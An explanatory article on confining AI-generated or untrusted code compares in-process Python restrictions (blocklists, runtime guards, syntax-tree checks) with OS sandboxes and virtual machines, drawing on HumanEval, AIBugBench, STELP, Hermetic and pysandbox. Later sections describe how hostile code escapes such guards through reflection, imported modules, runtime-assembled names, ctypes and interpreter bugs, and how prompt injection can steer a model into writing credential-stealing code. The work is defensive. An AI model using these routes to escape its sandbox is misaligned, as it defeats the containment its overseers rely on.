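# Running AI-generated or untrusted code: language-level restrictions compared with operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines

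## What separates a rule inside the program from a boundary outside it?

Untrusted code is code that someone runs without good reason to trust its author. Teachers run it when they grade programming homework, and web services run it when customers upload scripts. Language models now generate a large amount of it too. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents (programs in which a model writes code and runs commands on the user's machine), fewer than 40% ran the agent in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network and from university forums, so this figure is a rough estimate at best.

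One way to confine AI-generated or untrusted code is contract isolation, which puts rules inside the language or the process that runs the code, such as a list of modules the code may not import or a replacement for a dangerous function. (The name is not standard; programmers also speak of restricted execution or an in-process sandbox.) The other is to put a boundary around the whole process, enforced either by the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory, processes and the network, or by a virtual machine with its own kernel. Both methods can produce the same error message when a script tries to open a forbidden file, but they differ in how much has to work correctly for that to happen.

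### Four versions of one function

A harness is the program that receives untrusted code, runs it and collects the result. For example, a harness might request a Python function from a model to summarise a CSV file (a plain-text table with values separated by commas), import whatever code the model returns, and call the function.

| Version | What it does | Kind of code | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
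| Correct | Reads the file and returns a summary | Correct | None |
| Looping | Never reaches the end of its loop | Buggy | Exhaustion |
| Deleting | Tidies up after itself and, through a wrong path, deletes files outside its folder | Careless | Tampering |
| Stealing | Tries to read the user's credentials and send them to another machine | Hostile | Theft |

The names of the harms come from *OS isolation*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides about a teacher who grades homework by running it. In the slides, theft means a submission that reads the teacher's login keys and posts them to a web address. A tampering submission rewrites the test file so that every test passes, and an exhausting one spawns processes until the other grading jobs run short of resources. The slides' example of the fourth harm, escape, is a background process that keeps running after grading has finished. Here, escape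 more broadly means gaining access to anything outside the boundary that should confine the code. The deleting version would also count as an escape if someone had drawn a boundary around the folder and the code had got past it.

All four harms arise because a Python test run imports the student's file, and importing the file executes it under the teacher's account. The submission can therefore read whatever the teacher can read, though nobody decided to give it access to those files. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power that code has merely because of where it runs.

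Buggy code fails at its own job, careless code may do its job well but damage something else, and hostile code is code that someone wrote or steered to defeat the confinement. A harness can receive hostile code even from a well-behaved model serving a well-meaning user, usually through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. If a stranger supplied the CSV file and the harness shows the model a few of its rows, a sentence in one cell may be enough to make the model write the stealing version instead of the correct one. Prasakis therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary, and holds that the design is the same whether an injected instruction or the model's own error turned the agent hostile.

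This strictness can matter even when the code is only careless. Such code isn't written to get around a refusal, but many agents feed the error message back to the model and ask for another attempt, which may carry out the same deletion another way without anyone having intended it. UT Austin's slides acknowledge that most submissions are merely buggy, but still advise designing for the hostile one.

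### From `open()` to the disk

The correct version begins by opening the CSV file. The interpreter, the program that executes Python code, looks up the name `open` and finds a standard library function. According to the documentation of Python's *io* module, this function first raises an "auditing event" containing the path and mode, which other code in the process can listen for. For a text file, it then provides a stack of three objects: a text layer that turns bytes into characters, a buffer, and at the bottom a raw object that represents the operating system's file. So far everything has happened in the process's own memory, and the program cannot yet reach the disk.

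To get there, the process has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. Programs normally do this through small wrapper functions in a library, as Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* explains. In source code, a system call therefore looks like any other function call, a resemblance that the textbook chapter OSTEP's *Mechanism* discusses in an aside. But the University of San Francisco course notes *User Mode II* (2026) describe a system call as a function call whose other end lies across a privilege boundary. The two sides share no stack, so the arguments travel in processor registers. They also share no table of names, so a number identifies the function.

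The processor enforces that boundary. Applications run in user mode, where privileged instructions do not work. The xv6 guide's *User mode, supervisor mode, and system calls* describes how, in a small teaching system, a special instruction switches the processor to supervisor mode and, in the same step, jumps to an entry point specified by the kernel. A program can therefore choose when to enter the kernel but not where. It also cannot access kernel memory directly, because the processor translates every memory address through a page table, and in the design described in University of San Francisco's *User Mode I* (2026), the application's page table does not map the kernel.

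Once the system call enters the kernel, the kernel validates the arguments and looks for the file. *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System* (Gooch, 1999) describes this search on Linux. The kernel translates the path, piece by piece, into directory entries, which it keeps in a cache. The last entry leads to the inode, the record that represents the file itself. The kernel checks access rights, creates a structure for the open file, and enters that structure in a table belonging to the process. Python gets back a small integer, the file descriptor. Each later read passes this number to the kernel, which fetches the data from memory or from the disk. Deleting a file takes a different system call, `unlink`, which also enters the kernel.

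### Where each kind of rule acts

Contract isolation acts entirely before the processor switches to kernel mode. A pre-run check inspects the source text before the interpreter starts, a module ban takes effect at import, and a runtime guard replaces `open`. An OS sandbox, a set of limits that the kernel enforces on a process from outside it, acts after the switch.

The kernel already checks file access, but that check is of little use here. When a program calls `open()`, the kernel compares the user's permissions with the file's, as the textbook chapter *Privileges* explains. The deleting version and the stealing version both run as the user, so both pass. An OS sandbox adds a narrower rule for one particular process, at a point where the kernel already decides whether to allow access.

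The looping version may never call a replaced function, in which case the replacement can't stop it. The kernel can still end the process, because a hardware timer interrupts whatever is running at short intervals and returns control to the kernel.

One advantage of rules inside the process is that they can use the program's context. Dower (2018) notes in *PEP 578*, the design document for Python's auditing events, that an operating-system monitor may report that something started listening on a network port but be unable to tell which program state led to it. A guard inside the interpreter has access to the line number and the arguments, and can return an error message that a programmer or a model can act on.

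A runtime guard inside the program shares memory with the code it restrains. The page table keeps an application out of the kernel's memory, but it doesn't separate two pieces of Python in the same process. The guard, the table of names through which the interpreter finds it, and the list of modules it refuses are all objects in that process's memory. Code that the harness has imported can read and alter them much as the harness can. According to a copy of Python's documentation at remotebranch.eu, malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" auditing hooks that a program installs from Python.

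Dower reports that people have tried many times to sandbox CPython, the standard Python interpreter, and that every attempt has failed. He attributes this to the restricted code and the rest of Python needing the same machinery. For example, removing the ability to compile text into runnable code stops Python from importing modules from source, but keeping it leaves too many indirect ways for restricted code to reach it. This is one developer's summary in a design document, not a systematic survey, but the reason he gives doesn't depend on how carefully any particular sandbox was built.

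A guard that shares a process with untrusted code fails if the language gives the code a way to reach it, as ordinary Python does, but not every language does. According to MIT's operating-systems notes, processes can be isolated without hardware support by using a strongly typed language, as the Singularity operating system did, though users may then run only approved languages and compilers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, had already considered systems whose users could program only in FORTRAN. The study found that the main danger was a user who broke out of the language into raw machine code and so bypassed the run-time package, the software that policed the program. Its proposed remedy was to separate code strictly from data and to check every data reference, every jump and every input or output transfer.

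### What a guarantee has to state

"This sandbox is safe" is too vague to be useful. A usable guarantee must specify a property, a class of adversary, and a trusted computing base, which is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the debate over Dower's proposal in the mailing-list thread *PEP 578*, Pozdeev (2019) asked for a threat model and called talk of effective security measures pointless without one.

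UT Austin's slides give a concrete example of such a property for the grading job. The job may read the submission, write to a fresh 2 GiB scratch area, and use at most 1 GiB of memory, 128 processes and ten minutes. It may not connect to anything. The limits on reading, writing and connecting protect confidentiality and integrity, and the limits on resource use protect availability.

The adversary matters as much. Anderson judged that the commercial systems of 1972 gave limited protection against accidental violation and virtually none against deliberate penetration, because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain mistakes. Such controls are still worth having. A harness that stops the deleting version protects the user's files, but that success is not evidence that it would stop the stealing version.

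Lecture slides from MIT give the standard view that the trusted computing base is the kernel when hardware provides the isolation and the compiler when a typed language does. A runtime guard in Python can keep a function from deleting files outside its folder, provided that the interpreter works, the guard has no mistakes, and the function uses Python's ordinary means of deletion and doesn't tamper with the guard. The last condition depends on how the confined code behaves. Careless code usually meets it, but relying on hostile code to meet it makes the attacker's program part of the trusted computing base, so the guard guarantees nothing.

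### Three requirements from 1972

A standard for judging such mechanisms comes from work for the US Air Force, which needed to let people with different security clearances program the same computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the consultant James P. Anderson (1972), reporting for a panel of experts, based his solution on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

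1. It is always invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. It is tamper-proof, since a check that the checked program can alter is worth nothing.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know whether the first two requirements hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But the program relied on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, it was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Several penetration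 exercises against it had already succeeded.

A runtime guard on `open` does badly by the same test. The guard may be only ten lines long, but the interpreter beneath it also counts towards its size. It runs only when code goes through `open`. Dower gives a non-malicious example of this weakness, in which an administrator who monitors the `curl` command to record web requests misses the same request when it comes from Python's `urlretrieve`. The guard is also not tamper-proof in ordinary Python.

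The kernel of a modern system does much better on the first two requirements. Every system call must go through it, and a process can't write to the kernel's memory unless a kernel bug allows it. On size, it does worse than GCOS III did. Linux is a monolithic kernel, one big program, and any bug in a kernel could be a security exploit, according to MIT's slides. Virtual machines are partly an attempt to put something smaller in the kernel's place. Anderson's panel had already proposed exploring a control program that would give each user a separate virtual machine.

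Testing can't make up for a missing third requirement. The Air Force had "tiger teams" that tried to break into its systems, but Anderson doubted their value because a team's failure to get in left the system's security unknown. Running ten thousand generated functions in a harness without an incident is even weaker evidence of security, since very likely hardly any of them contained an attempt to break out.

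## How do banned modules, runtime guards and pre-run checks work?

Most harnesses that confine code from inside Python combine pre-run checks, module bans and runtime guards with a time limit, which depends on the kernel.

### Reading the code before it runs

A pre-run check usually parses the source into a syntax tree, the structure that Python itself builds before it runs a program, because a text search for `open` would also flag the word in a harmless comment. The line `text = open(path)` becomes an assignment node with a call node beneath it, and the call node holds the name `open` and the argument `path`. The checker visits every node, compares its type and any names in it with a list, and rejects the program if it finds something forbidden. A rejected program does no harm because none of it has run. The check also takes little computation. According to *Evaluating and Improving the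 Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), such an analysis typically applies 50 to 100 rules, and the work grows in proportion to the number of rules and the size of the tree.

Some lists forbid whole kinds of statement. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes DrugClaw, a system that answers questions about medicines by having a model write short programs that retrieve evidence. DrugClaw rejects any program that contains a `while` loop, a class definition, a `with` block, asynchronous code, an unnamed function, or a declaration that reaches variables outside the current function. Banning `while` removes the most common kind of endless loop, but DrugClaw still needs its timer because a `for` loop never ends if its body keeps adding to the list it loops over.

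Import rules use the same tree. The blocklist in *MoMHa* (2026) stops a program from importing `os` and `subprocess`, which can delete files and start other programs, `socket` and `requests`, which reach the network, and at least a dozen other modules. DrugClaw instead has an allowlist, which permits only four modules, for JSON data, mathematics, text patterns and statistics. Forgetting a module is more dangerous with a blocklist, because a harmful program can then run, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a gap in an allowlist breaks a legitimate program and somebody complains.

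DrugClaw's strictness rarely gets in the way of programs written to comply with its rules. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* reports that the checks reject fewer than 1% of generated programs. *MoMHa* loosens its list for mathematical problems, permitting `eval`, which runs a piece of text as Python, because the programs there use it to parse expressions. If that text is created only when the program runs, the pre-run check can't inspect it.

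*SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences by having a model write small Python functions. Its prompts contain rows of the user's data, which leaves it open to prompt injection. Its checker accepts imports only from a short list. It rejects `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` and `getattr`, along with any attribute whose name begins with two underscores, which Python uses for its internals. It allows only imports and function definitions at the top level of the file, because importing a file executes it. The framework for research groups in *MuninAI* (2026) deals with the same problem by turning on its sandbox at the first import rather than when the tests start.

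SeqMaestro compiles the same syntax tree it inspected. A harness that checked the tree but then gave Python the original text would depend on two separate parses of that text giving the same result.

Pre-run checks can find more errors in some languages than in others. The framework in *MuninAI* compiles C++, which catches type errors that the linter it uses for R cannot. It labels every result "executed", "compiled" or "linted" to show the user how far the check went. The harness picks the check according to the language. If the model decided whether its own code needed a sandbox, it would have an incentive to give whichever answer was easiest for it.

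### Taking functions away

A harness can shorten the table in which Python looks up built-in functions such as `open` and `eval`, so that generated code gets an error when it calls a missing function. DrugClaw's table has 24 names, mostly for counting, sorting and converting values. *ExecuGraph* (2026) describes a harness that leaves out `eval`, `exec`, `compile` and the ability to write files, and that blocks the import of five modules. It runs the code in a fresh Python process with a default limit of five seconds. This process inherits none of the harness's environment variables, the named settings that a program receives at start-up, which often include secret access tokens. Code that gets around the other restrictions therefore still won't find those tokens in its environment.

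OpenAI wrote an often-copied runtime guard for HumanEval, a set of programming problems for testing code-writing models. The *human-eval* harness runs each model's answers against tests. In the version that Hugging Face adapted, the harness starts a separate process, moves into a temporary folder, calls the guard function, `reliability_guard`, and then executes the model's answer in that same process.

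The guard sets about thirty functions to `None`, Python's value for "nothing", so that calling them fails. These include the usual functions for deleting, moving and renaming files, changing permissions or folders, starting programs and killing processes. The guard also blocks imports of five modules, among them `psutil`, which can inspect and stop other processes. It can set a memory limit through the kernel, but Hugging Face's harness calls it without one. The harness sets a timer, and the parent process kills the child if it is still running a second after the time limit.

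The list leaves out `open` and every network function, which fits the guard's purpose. According to the comment in its code, the guard is meant to stop generated code from interfering with the test, for example by deleting files or endlessly spawning processes, and is "NOT a security sandbox". OpenAI disabled the line that executes the answers so that users would have to read a warning before enabling it, and strongly encourages them to run such code only inside a robust sandbox. The line is active in Hugging Face's copy. All Hands' coding-agent project reuses the function in *evaluation.mint.utils* and includes the same warning.

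The harness's cleanup step shows the weakness of running the guard and the untrusted code in the same process. The harness needs some of the disabled functions to delete its temporary folder afterwards, so it saves three of the originals before calling the guard and restores them at the end. The originals therefore stay in the process's memory while the untrusted code runs.

Hermetic, a tool that wraps Python programs in runtime guards, replaces functions with versions that check a policy and raise an error if it forbids the call. Blocking even one kind of action takes many replacements. To stop a program from starting other programs, Hermetic's *Subprocess Guard* replaces seven functions in the `subprocess` module, about twenty in `os`, others in two more modules, and the lower-level functions beneath them. The guards also have to load first, because a module that has already saved a reference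 to an original function will keep using it.

Hermetic's *Threat Model* states that the tool "is not a security boundary" and that code written specifically to defeat it will succeed. The developers recommend it for tests that should never touch the network, plugins that write files where they shouldn't, and a non-malicious model that installs a package without asking. For untrusted code, they advise running Hermetic inside an OS sandbox. Hermetic's *AI Policy* gives the same advice for hostile agents.

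### AIBugBench's design

AIBugBench, a benchmark that compares models on four coding tasks, combines most of these techniques. According to AIBugBench's *Security* and the code extracts in its *API Reference*, a run proceeds roughly as follows.

1. An audit script checks that the guards exist and then attempts some forbidden actions, such as starting a program. Every attempt must fail. If one succeeds, the harness aborts the run, unless the user has chosen an "unsafe" mode that bypasses the audit and disables the protections.
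2. The harness creates a temporary folder and copies the inputs into it. It clears the environment variables, keeps a few harmless ones, and points the "home" variable at a new folder inside the temporary one.
3. The harness starts a separate Python process. Python automatically imports a module named `sitecustomize` at start-up if it finds one, and AIBugBench puts its guards there, so they are in place before the first line of generated code. Python has an isolated mode that ignores outside settings, but AIBugBench can't use it because it would stop Python from loading this module.
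4. While the code runs, the guards refuse `eval`, `exec` and `compile`, the creation of processes, and network sockets, the objects through which a program sends and receives data. A replacement for Python's import function refuses several modules. One is `ctypes`, which calls compiled machine code directly. Another is `pickle`, which can run code while it loads stored data. The guards also block the reloading of modules, which could restore the original functions.
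5. For file operations, a guard first works out where a path really leads, following any links and any steps up to a parent folder. It refuses the operation if the result lies outside the temporary folder.
6. When the code finishes, the harness collects the outputs and deletes the folder. If time runs out first, it kills the process and everything that process has started.

The kernel enforces only a few of these rules.

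| Rule | Enforcer | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| No `eval`, `exec` or `compile` | Python | Replaced functions |
| No banned modules | Python | Replaced import function |
| No new processes | Python | Replaced functions; on Windows, also a kernel cap if an extra package is present |
| No files outside the folder | Python | Path check in replaced functions |
| No network | Python | Replaced socket functions |
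| No access to the harness's own memory | Kernel | Separate process |
| Limits on processor time, memory, file size and open files | Kernel | Resource limits on Linux and macOS; on Windows, a memory cap if the extra package is present |
| Limit on total running time | Harness and kernel | The harness asks the kernel to kill the processes |

AIBugBench guarantees that, in default mode, the child process cannot start other processes, run dynamic code, import banned modules, access files outside its temporary folder or open network sockets. Python enforces all of these restrictions. AIBugBench's threat model excludes flaws in the Python interpreter, native code inside C extensions (compiled libraries that Python loads) and escapes through the kernel. It also excludes protecting the host machine as a whole, and the project recommends containers or virtual machines for that. The project plans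 to add an option to run the child process in a container.

The word "cannot" in the guarantee is too strong, even with those exclusions. The threat model covers code that tampers with the guards, and AIBugBench hides its references to the original functions to make this harder, but the documentation claims only that this *reduces* such bypasses. The documentation also claims that the audit verifies the guarantee, but the audit cannot do so because it tests only the routes its developers have thought of. The audit is still a useful safeguard against a more likely accident, in which someone changes the harness and the guards silently stop loading.

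### STELP, which runs the program itself

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, present a system from the bank Capital One that takes over running generated code. The name stands for "Secure Transpiler and Executor of LLM-Generated Programs" (a transpiler translates source code into other source code). They want to run code faster, since a separate container for every request adds overhead, but they favour combining several layers of defence.

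STELP first parses the code into a syntax tree and checks it against a "safe grammar configuration", the subset of Python that the user allows. If the tree passes, STELP walks through it and executes one node at a time, with a dedicated function for each type of node. For `x = 1 + 3`, it evaluates the two numbers, adds them and records the value of `x` among the variables it tracks. Before calling a function, it looks up the name in its list of permitted functions. Because every step passes through its own code, STELP can also count loop iterations and limit how deeply functions call one another. It adds time limits and automatic retries to calls to outside tools such as databases, and runs these calls in isolation through a separate service.

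Some violations appear only while the program is running. In one example in *STELP*, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and finally tries to open a network socket. STELP stops it at the last line, after the database has presumably changed. A check that rejected the whole program before it ran would have avoided this half-finished state.

To test detection, Shinde and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, inject 12 standard types of vulnerability into correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems. Human annotators removed the failed attempts, leaving 470 unsafe programs alongside the 164 safe originals. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and correctly ran 98.1% of the safe ones, wrongly stopping about three. CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches generated code for insecure patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

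The perfect score is less impressive because Shinde and colleagues fitted the allowlist to the same programs on which they measured false alarms. They wrote the configuration by hand to contain the minimum permissions that the safe programs needed, then adjusted it slightly. New tasks would probably produce more false alarms. In 311 of the 470 cases, STELP stopped the program because it called a function that wasn't on the list, and in 70 because it contained an obvious endless loop. Another 30 stopped with errors that share their names with ordinary Python errors, such as a missing key or a division by zero.

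Many of the "unsafe" programs are merely buggy. One type of vulnerability is opening a file without closing it, and another is writing past the end of a list, which Python prevents anyway. The prompt told Llama to inject a given type of fault but didn't tell it to evade STELP's rules. The test therefore shows that a tight allowlist catches careless mistakes and crude attacks, but it doesn't measure resistance to someone who knows the rules. The comparison with CodeShield is also lopsided, because CodeShield supports only 2 of the 12 types in the test, according to Shinde and colleagues.

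In a test of 262 other programs, each run 30 times in STELP and 30 times in ordinary Python, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93. The mean is higher because of a few slow programs, the worst of which took 520 milliseconds longer. Loops had the largest overhead of the statements timed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* estimates that a container takes 200 to 500 milliseconds to start from cold and about 50 if a pool of containers is kept ready. For a short script STELP is clearly faster, even allowing for different machines. But a container's start-up delay occurs only once, while STELP's overhead grows with every statement, so a long calculation may well run faster in a container. The design in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses both methods, checking the syntax tree before the container starts.

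On a further 361 programs that fitted its configuration, STELP always produced the same output as ordinary Python. STELP executes each statement itself, so it could easily have got some detail of the language wrong.

### The summary function in three harnesses

The documented rules imply different outcomes for the four versions of the CSV function. The table's STELP entries are for the configuration used in the detection test.

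| Version | HumanEval's guard | AIBugBench | STELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Runs | Runs, if the CSV file is among the copied inputs | Fails, because `open` is not on the list |
| Looping | The timer stops it | The time limit stops it | A loop rule or the time limit stops it |
| Deleting | Fails at the deletion | Fails at the path check | Fails, because the deletion functions are not on the list |
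| Stealing, written plainly | Runs | Fails at the credentials file | Fails at the import or the call to `open` |

HumanEval's guard protects the user's files from the deleting version but doesn't stop the stealing version, which needs only to read a file and use the network. AIBugBench blocks both actions. However, only its path check protects the credentials, and that check applies only if the code opens files through the functions AIBugBench has replaced.

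STELP's refusal of the correct version is easy to fix. The harness can read the CSV file itself and pass the text to the function, so the function needs no file access. Hermetic's developers recommend this approach to anyone who deploys an agent: where possible, the agent should receive the document or database row it needs instead of the ability to fetch it. STELP's rules then no longer block the correct version, but they still stop the deleting and stealing versions.

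### What a contract can promise and the kernel cannot

Contract rules can be worth keeping even inside a virtual machine, because some requirements concern things a program can do without calling the kernel. For example, if a benchmark is to give the same score every time, the code it tests shouldn't read the clock or use random numbers. DrugClaw's four permitted modules include neither `time` nor `random`. The kernel can't easily enforce such a rule, because Linux programs usually read the clock from memory that the kernel shares with them, without making a system call, and generating pseudo-random numbers takes only arithmetic once the program has a starting value.

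Banning modules isn't quite enough to make results repeatable, however. Python can go through the same set of strings in a different order from one run to the next, because it randomises part of how it stores them unless the user fixes a starting value. The harness therefore has to fix that value too. AIBugBench is advertised as deterministic, but none of its documented guards covers the clock or random numbers, so whether its results are repeatable depends partly on what the generated code does.

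A contract can also restrict a program to approved functions and check how it uses them. Shinde and colleagues designed STELP to catch calls to nonexistent tools and calls with invalid arguments, both common errors in generated code. At the kernel level, sensible and mistaken database requests both appear only as data sent over a permitted connection, so kernel restrictions can't separate them.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 checks for control programs written by language models. Only six concern security, including one that catches programs that store a value on the function itself between calls, which could make the same input give different answers. The others require, for instance, that each output stays within a set range, that every path through the program returns an answer, and that the program guards against division by zero.

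A syntax check also can't verify some requirements. The framework in *MuninAI* can't simply ban numbers written directly into the code, because syntax doesn't show whether a number is a legitimate setting or data the model made up. Running the code helps only a little more, because a program can finish without an error and still give the wrong result.

The clearest everyday advantage of a contract is its error messages. An example in Hermetic's *User-space sandbox runner for Python console scripts* shows that when Hermetic stops a program from looking up a web address, it reports that the policy has disabled the network and names the address. Hermetic's *CLI usage* lists different exit codes for an action blocked by a guard and a failure in Hermetic itself, so the harness can distinguish the two. The kernel, by contrast, typically returns a short code that means "permission denied". HumanEval's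 guard is even less helpful, because calling a function that it has set to `None` produces only an error that `None` is not callable.

Good error messages matter most when a model has to correct its own code. STELP passes the details of a violation to a second language model, which turns them into advice for the first. In Shinde and colleagues' test on unsafe programs, 90.2% were repaired in fewer than two retries, while 8% needed more than ten. The framework in *MuninAI* stops after three attempts, or immediately if the same error comes back, since a repeated error suggests that the model is stuck. A low limit also helps security. If a prompt injection is steering the model, each retry is another chance to get harmful code past the checker, and each precise error message makes that easier.

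## Why does hostile code get past these rules?

The rules described so far mostly restrict which names code can use. But a Python name is only a label in a table, and the object it refers to stays in memory as long as anything else in the process, such as one of Python's own libraries, uses it. An attacker therefore looks for another way to reach the same object.

### Routes to a forbidden function

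One way hostile code gets past these rules is reflection, a program's ability to examine its own parts while it runs. In Python, every value has a reference to its type, a function has a reference to its module's global variables, and an error has a record of the functions that were running when it occurred. Debuggers and error reports depend on these links. A program can start from something harmless, such as a piece of text or an error it caused on purpose, and follow the links until it reaches a function the harness removed. To prevent this with a blocklist, a developer has to know every path and ban at least one link in each. An allowlist of modules and functions doesn't help much, because following a link needs no import and often no function call. The allowlist also has to cover attributes, the named parts of an object that a program reaches by writing a dot and a name after the object.

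Allowed modules provide a second path. A module that imports another keeps a reference to it, and any program that has the first module can read that reference. Banning `os` therefore achieves little if a permitted module has imported it. Agenta, a platform for building and testing applications based on language models, had this weakness. It let users submit Python code to score a model's answers and confined that code with a library called RestrictedPython, but its developers had put `numpy`, the usual Python library for numerical work, on the list of safe modules. According to *CVE-2026-27952* in the US National Vulnerability Database, submitted code could use `numpy` to reach Python's inspection tools, and use those to reach functions that run operating-system commands. The scoring code ran inside the server's own process, so anyone with an account could take control of the server.

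A program can also assemble a forbidden name while it runs, after any pre-run check has finished. It can join fragments of text, or decode something that looks like data, and have Python look up the resulting name. PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of AI agents, filtered code by its syntax tree. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40158*, the filter examined only attributes written out in the source, so it missed those looked up at run time.

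Assembling a name helps against an allowlist only if some permitted function looks up names or runs text as code. SeqMaestro's checker bans `getattr`, Python's usual function for such lookups, but other functions do the same thing less obviously. Python's text-formatting method can read an object's attributes if the template names them. PraisonAI had replaced `getattr` with a guarded version, but according to GitLab's advisory database, the formatting method does its lookups in the interpreter's compiled C code, which doesn't use the replacement. Confined code could therefore read every attribute on the blocklist.

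Native extensions are compiled code, so they bypass Python's tables and can make a system call without calling a replaced function. The `ctypes` module, which AIBugBench bans, lets an ordinary Python program do the same. Dower proposed separate audit events for loading a compiled library, finding a function in it, and accessing arbitrary memory through `ctypes`. A monitor can use these to detect when a program enters native code, but it can't detect what the machine code does next unless that code reports its own actions. An allowlist can exclude all native modules, but then it also excludes `numpy` and `pandas`. A function that summarises a CSV file might well need `pandas`, the usual library for tables of data.

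Finally, hostile code may exploit a memory error in the interpreter. CPython is a large program written in C, which doesn't automatically check that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. If a bug lets ordinary Python operations overwrite the wrong part of memory, an attacker may be able to make the process run machine code of their choice. Many such bugs only crash the program, but they are common enough to matter. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, the Python developer Victor Stinner (2013) complained that there were too many ways to crash Python using common types and functions.

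| Route | Does it defeat an allowlist? | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Yes, if the list covers only modules and functions | Permit specific attributes for each type of object |
| References held by allowed modules | Yes | Remove the module, or offer a wrapper with a few safe functions |
| Names assembled at run time | Only if a permitted function looks up names or runs text | Leave out such functions, or check each lookup as it happens |
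| Native extensions | Only if the list includes a native module | Exclude native modules |
| Memory errors in the interpreter | Yes, if permitted operations can trigger the error | Update the interpreter, and put a boundary outside the process |

### What a checker cannot know in advance

Even a perfectly written pre-run check is limited by a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

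Strictly, the theorem covers only properties of the input-output function a program computes. "Calls a banned function" is not quite such a property, because two programs can return the same summary of a CSV file even if only one of them deletes something along the way. The theorem does apply if we count a program's calls as part of its output, and there is also a direct proof.

1. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever call `delete`.
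2. Take any program that only calculates, and build a new one that runs it and then calls `delete`.
3. The new program calls `delete` if the calculation finishes, and never calls it if the calculation goes on for ever.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker can't exist.

For example, a summary function might first search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and delete the user's files if it finds one. A checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, to decide whether this function will ever delete anything.

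A checker that always gives a verdict must therefore miss some bad programs or reject some good ones, and most do both. DrugClaw's ban on `while` loops rejects many harmless programs, and a filter that searches for forbidden names misses a program that assembles them as it runs. A checker can catch every bad program by rejecting everything it can't prove safe, but then it will reject more good ones.

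A runtime guard decides whether to allow each call as it happens, and fails when the code takes a route that bypasses it. Rice's theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the guard doesn't have to predict what the code will do. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. If the harness stops every program after ten seconds, someone could in principle find out what a program does with a given file by running it and watching. But that requires a safe place to run it, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

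Dower writes that there is "not yet" any feasible way to determine generically whether an operation is safe, but a check that correctly judges every program before it runs will never be possible.

### Python's own attempts

Python once included a module for running untrusted code, called `rexec` (short for "restricted execution"). It gave the code a reduced set of built-in functions and a controlled way to import modules. In 2001, Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class that gave code new ways to escape `rexec`, and nobody took on the work of fixing them. Python's developers disabled the module in version 2.3, in 2003, and left it out of Python 3.

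People still wanted to run untrusted code safely inside Python, as `rexec` had promised. A programmer known as Tav wrote a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner nevertheless thought the idea was promising, added more protections, and released the result as pysandbox in June 2010. He used it in a chat bot that ran Python code on a French help channel, where most of the users were hackers trying to escape the sandbox.

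The first hole appeared three months later. Confined code could alter the table of built-in functions that pysandbox relied on. Stinner wanted to replace this table with a tamper-resistant type, but CPython accepted only an ordinary dictionary there, so he blocked the common operations that remove dictionary entries. Soon afterwards someone found another dictionary method that could do the same damage, and he blocked that too. More holes appeared seven months later. He removed the time limit because it didn't work on long calculations inside compiled functions. He also blocked an attribute that could crash the interpreter, but had to unblock it on Python 2.5 because of a different bug.

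In 2013, participants in a security contest found two more holes in pysandbox in less than a day. One let an attacker use reflection to follow the record attached to an error back into trusted code. The other involved `compile`, which turns text into runnable code and has no obvious connection with reading files. Python displays the offending line when it reports a syntax error, which let an attacker read files on the disk a line at a time. Stinner fixed both holes and then gave up on the design.

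He called pysandbox "broken by design" partly because blocking `open` would never be enough. The `compile` hole had convinced him that unrelated functions could give indirect access to the same files. A flaw anywhere in Python's core could also defeat the sandbox, and two of the core's directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C, far too many to audit carefully.

Stinner's other reason was that he thought the protections had made pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. Programs couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, and the harness couldn't pass them arbitrary objects. He couldn't relax any of the protections because the sandbox needed all of them. Companies had contacted him about using pysandbox in their web applications, and he now advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox, such as one based on a Linux feature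 that restricts system calls.

This is one developer's account of a spare-time project. But Stinner had good reason to want it to work, and other developers had warned him beforehand. In *Challenge*, one of them, Fijalkowski (2016), recalled trying and failing to convince him that the approach was unworkable.

Fijalkowski was replying to a new attempt from April 2016, when a developer named Jon revived the idea of a restricted mode and invited Python's developer mailing list to break it. Stinner told Jon not to waste his time. He pointed out that Jon's sandbox gave full access to Python's text type, which alone relied on about 20,000 lines of C, and that a single line giving access to Python's real table of names would be enough to defeat the sandbox.

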